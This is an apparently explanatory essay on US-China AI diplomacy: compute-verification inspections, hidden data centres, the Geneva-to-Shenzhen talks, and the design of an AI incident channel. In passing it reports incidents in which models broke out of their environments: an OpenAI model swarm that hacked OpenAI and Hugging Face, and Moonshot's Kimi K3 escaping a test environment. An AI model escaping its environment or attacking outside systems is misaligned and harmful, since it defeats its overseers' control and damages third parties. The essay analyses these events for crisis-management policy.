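A 45 percent chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where a government gained one point by cheating on a compliant rival, a penalty of about 2.2 points would remove the temptation. Repeated inspections also help. If inspectors choose five sites at random every three months and the same two keep breaking the rules, they have about a 91 percent chance of visiting at least one of those two within a year.

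These figures hold only if inspectors always recognise a violation when they visit the right site. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance that five inspections detect a violation falls from 45 percent to about 24 percent. The host must also not learn which sites were chosen early enough to move the forbidden work.

False alarms are a danger too. If inspectors wrongly suspect an honest site in 2 percent of visits, the chance of at least one false alarm in visits to 20 honest sites is about 33 percent. A government that already doubts its rival might treat that alarm as proof of cheating, and the rival might see it as a deliberate insult. An agreement therefore needs a way to investigate unclear results before anyone imposes a penalty.

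### Data centres that nobody declares

Random inspections also cover only the sites that the host declares. If a country declares 20 data centres and hides another, inspectors can visit all 20 and learn nothing about the hidden one. A brief by scientific advisers to the United Nations (2025) points out that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside oversight.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before it becomes hard to find. A site with about 10,000 H100s uses around 10 megawatts of electricity and needs large cooling equipment that usually shows up in satellite images. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hotel or supermarket, and a site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container. The paper bases its satellite limit on one study, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts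 and missed all four below it.

Small sites can still do a lot of computing over time. At 40 percent of full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ limit in Scher and colleagues' draft in about three days, and a container with 100 would take nine or ten months. This is presumably why the draft would also require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, although inspectors would struggle to find a cluster that small. Better training methods make the problem worse because they reduce the computing needed for a given ability.

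Sales records offer another way to find hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the data centres for only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They also conclude that nobody could rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state took trouble to hide it, though the larger sites would be difficult to conceal.

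It would be easier to follow new chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is practical because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips. But China increasingly makes its own AI chips, and American officials could not follow those from the factory without Beijing's help. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing such rules at home.

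A hidden training site is less of a problem if a safety standard requires tests only before a public release, because the other country can examine the model once it comes out, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Other countries cannot examine a model that a laboratory or an army keeps to itself, so a standard that covered such models would also require inspectors to find the computers.

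## 2024 to 2026: the US-China talks on AI and the incident channel

Most of those verification methods would first need an agreement between the two governments. By early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open an incident channel, a designated line for telling each other about dangerous AI events. They had not published rules for using the channel.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

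Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and the first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards, the White House said American officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its officials had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology.

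No second session took place before Biden left office in January 2025. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who has studied these talks, writes that past US-China efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or collapsed over unrelated disputes. The Geneva session seems to have turned into an airing of grievances, and the American election then removed the officials who might have tried again.

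On 16 November 2024, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, so neither could easily deny it later. But the statement covered only that decision, not the risk that a computer's false warning of incoming missiles could push a president towards a launch.

### Beijing, May 2026

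Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University (2026) credits the meeting with making dialogue on AI more pragmatic, but accounts differ on what the leaders agreed. According to Kimmel, they announced a dialogue on AI safety but gave few details. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed an official dialogue without formalising it. Both accounts could be right if the leaders announced that they intended to hold a dialogue but set no date or agenda.

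The Chinese account of the summit also urged the two countries to "make better use of communication channels", including those between their armed forces, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*. But before the trip, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

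### New York and Washington, September 2026

Several accidents that summer made the subject more urgent. In July a swarm of OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. After Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from a British test environment, the United States and China each had a failure of this kind to discuss.

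On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and that its next meeting might be in two months. The United States had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but Bessent did not explain how it would work.

China's commerce ministry called the meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva, so the meeting was the first only under that mechanism, a qualification that news reports such as *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) left out. Bessent and He now oversee the AI talks. They meet regularly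 and have their presidents' attention, which the diplomats in Geneva may have lacked. But Bessent and He mainly deal with tariffs, so a trade dispute could halt the AI talks too, and neither official's staff would normally investigate a rogue model.

Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments described the result in separate texts, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

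| | White House | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Under researchers' narrower definition, none of the summer's accidents would have counted as an "SI incident". Washington presumably doesn't intend to exclude them, and a written definition would make that clear.

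*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the AI dialogue and the incident channel as the seventh item. The ministry added that the two armed forces would conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither government has explained which line an official should use if a military AI system malfunctions.

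The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship.

### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

In October officials were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one result of the next summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the United States expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. That is the closest the official talks have publicly come to a shared safety standard. However, EconoTimes'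 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not mention these subjects.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports.

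The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also reached an agreement on military AI. According to the Reuters report published by AsiaOne, he said both that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first description would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. "Involved" is also vague, because even an officer who has two seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved.

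Bessent's account is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also less well documented, because it comes from an interview with one American official, while both governments published the Lima wording. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but was a recommendation about AI in general. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

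*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported a wider agreement on AI safety. The article is poor evidence that the governments accepted any common rules, because BigGo is a news aggregator and no official text containing the phrase "minimum guardrails" seems to be public.

It is also uncertain whether the exchange due in November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had still not announced a date for the exchange, and there seems to be no public record of a separate session since. Either government could count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, in which case the officials who would have to compare testing methods may not have met.

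Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which will probably take up much of the meeting. Stan (2026) writes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the G20 itself is unlikely to produce AI rules, because the United States has asked it not to govern AI.

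### What a working channel needs

Bessent has said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. To do that, officials need to know when to call, whom to call and what to say.

| Requirement | Purpose | What the governments have made public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of an incident | Both sides know which events to report | None, though the first American proposal covered threats to national security |
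| Contact points | Someone with authority and technical help answers at any hour | No names or offices |
| Severity levels | The receiver can tell a contained escape from an attack in progress | None |
| Time limit | The warning arrives while it is still useful | "Promptly", with no number of hours |
| Way to confirm facts | The receiver does not have to rely on the caller's word | None |

The attack on Hugging Face shows why the definition matters. The platform distributes Chinese models as well as American ones, so Chinese developers had reason to want an early warning. Yet an American official could have decided that the attack did not threaten national security and that no call was needed. A broader definition, covering any model that breaks into an outside system, would have required one. It would also produce many more calls, so severity levels are useful. A minor escape could go into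 a monthly summary, while an attack still under way would justify a call at any hour.

A rule that governments must warn each other within 24 hours achieves little if a company takes ten days to tell its own government. OpenAI or Moonshot will usually learn of an escape before any official does. China's AI regulations already require some incident reporting, as RAND noted in 2025, so Beijing may be better prepared for such a rule than Washington.

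Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. Suppose a Chinese model that has escaped from its developer starts breaking into American hospital networks. American officials think there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing ordered it. They also believe that Beijing would call to explain in 90 percent of accidents, and in 60 percent of deliberate attacks, since an attacker would want a cover story. If a call comes, the chance that the attack was deliberate is

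(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.22

The table applies the same calculation to two other responses, again starting from 30 percent.

| Beijing's response | Likelihood after an accident | Likelihood after a deliberate attack | Chance of a deliberate attack, given this response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls to explain | 90% | 60% | 22% |
| Does not call | 10% | 40% | 63% |
| Lets American experts check the records | 80% | 10% | 5% |

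The numbers are invented, but they show why a call alone changes so little. Opening the records would be closer to a costly signal in Kydd's sense. If the model had copied itself onto a hospital's server, for example, investigators could compare that copy with a cryptographic commitment from the developer, without the developer having to reveal everything.

Silence is the most dangerous response in this example. Once a channel exists, officials can no longer explain silence by saying they didn't know whom to call, so an unanswered phone looks suspicious. A channel that people don't use in a crisis could therefore leave both sides worse off than if they had none.

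### Calls that went unanswered

The two countries have struggled to communicate in a crisis before. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it was an accident caused by a targeting error. The two presidents had agreed on a direct line the year before, but American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. President Jiang Zemin did not speak to Bill Clinton until a week after the bombing.

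In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline. The Chinese military did not take the call. China's defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

The equipment worked in both cases. Chinese leaders may have wanted to agree on a position before speaking, and in 1999 many people in China did not believe that the bombing was accidental. Refusing a call was also a way to show anger. Technical experts at each end of an AI channel could exchange facts while their leaders were still agreeing on a position, but they could do little if a leader did not want the call answered.

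Political disputes can also shut down routine contacts. China suspended climate talks and several military and law enforcement dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. A similar visit could plausibly close the AI channel too, even though an escaped model would still be just as dangerous.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some journalists have compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The actual line between Washington and Moscow, opened in 1963, carried written messages. The two governments used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when they had little trust in each other. Their operators regularly exchanged test messages to check that the line worked and that somebody was at the other end. The United States and China could do the same with little effort.

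### What each government suspects

Kratsios supports the dialogue but wants strict limits on it. "International dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," he wrote after the September summit, and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Trump has argued that regulating AI would help China overtake the United States, and he said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

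The American position is more defensible than the slogans suggest. An international rule could restrain American companies more than Chinese ones, because journalists and courts watch American companies closely. Kimmel cites the precedent of 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. The promise did not last, and nobody could enforce it, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". Some American officials also suspect Beijing of using long negotiations to delay any change. American accusations of distillation came less than two weeks before the September talks opened.

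Chinese officials fear that talk of safety is a way to hold their country back. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chips. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and the foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering". Amodei does not speak for the American government, and Trump opposes a slowdown, but the essay gave Chinese readers grounds to connect safety with containment.

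Xi's calls for joint safeguards also fit China's interests, since a country that is slightly behind has good reason to want the leading country to accept common limits. But Kimmel doubts that Beijing wants to negotiate while it is behind, and thinks it may prefer to catch up first, as it appears to be doing with nuclear weapons. The two governments may also agree on wording but disagree about what it means. In July Xi asked for AI that is "secure and controllable", and Kimmel notes that each government may use such phrases to mean protecting users or protecting its own technology from foreign threats.

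Both governments have kept talking despite all this. After the September summit, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that China had described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also argued that the two countries should build up their contacts on AI.

### Will the channel be used?

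Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, thinks the channel could become the first US-China mechanism designed for AI crises. Sun believes it does not require "strategic mutual trust" beforehand, because it rests on the two countries' shared vulnerability. Xiao, also at Tsinghua, says that Chinese diplomats more often put trust first. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American consultancy, is closer to the diplomats' view. Chen considered the New York meeting a success but expects that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built".

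Events support Sun on the creation of the channel. Bessent announced the American proposal on 20 September, the same month as the distillation accusations, and within a week both governments had said they would set up the channel. But that promise was a weak signal by Kydd's test, because it did not require either government to report anything.

Using the channel is harder, because the calling government may have to admit that a company it regulates has lost control of a model. Manoj Harjani, an AI governance researcher in Singapore, calls the channel an easily achievable confidence-building measure, meaning a modest step to reduce fear and misreading. But he questions whether the two sides will use it effectively, and notes that the plan leaves out the private sector. Companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about accidents. Kimmel proposes asking companies and other outside experts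 for public comments, as Washington did when planning new trade arrangements with China.

Some incidents, such as an attempt by terrorists to make a pathogen with a model, would be easier to report because neither government would have to admit to much. Kimmel's informal poll gave some support for starting with such incidents. He asked 13 specialists to rate 12 possible subjects for the talks, from 1 to 5, on their value and on how likely an official dialogue was to make progress on them. Seven were former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six worked on AI safety or unofficial dialogues.

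Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about the chances of a productive dialogue. The former officials put the odds above even for only two subjects, nuclear risk and the use of new models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about almost every subject. When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, the leading subjects were nuclear risk, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state groups, and AI help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons.

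Thirteen people drawn largely from one diplomat's contacts can't show what American experts generally believe, and Kimmel polled no serving Chinese officials. The former officials' pessimism still deserves some weight, since they had seen earlier dialogues fail. They may have been right about nuclear risk. According to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026), the three leaders announced an agreement on it in Shenzhen.

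The two governments could test the AI channel before they need it. Washington could send a report on the Hugging Face attack, and Beijing could send one on Kimi K3's escape. Journalists have already covered both, so the reports could leave out any remaining secrets and still be useful. Officials would learn who answers, how long a reply takes and whether the two countries define an incident the same way, though the exchange would prove little about either side's intentions.
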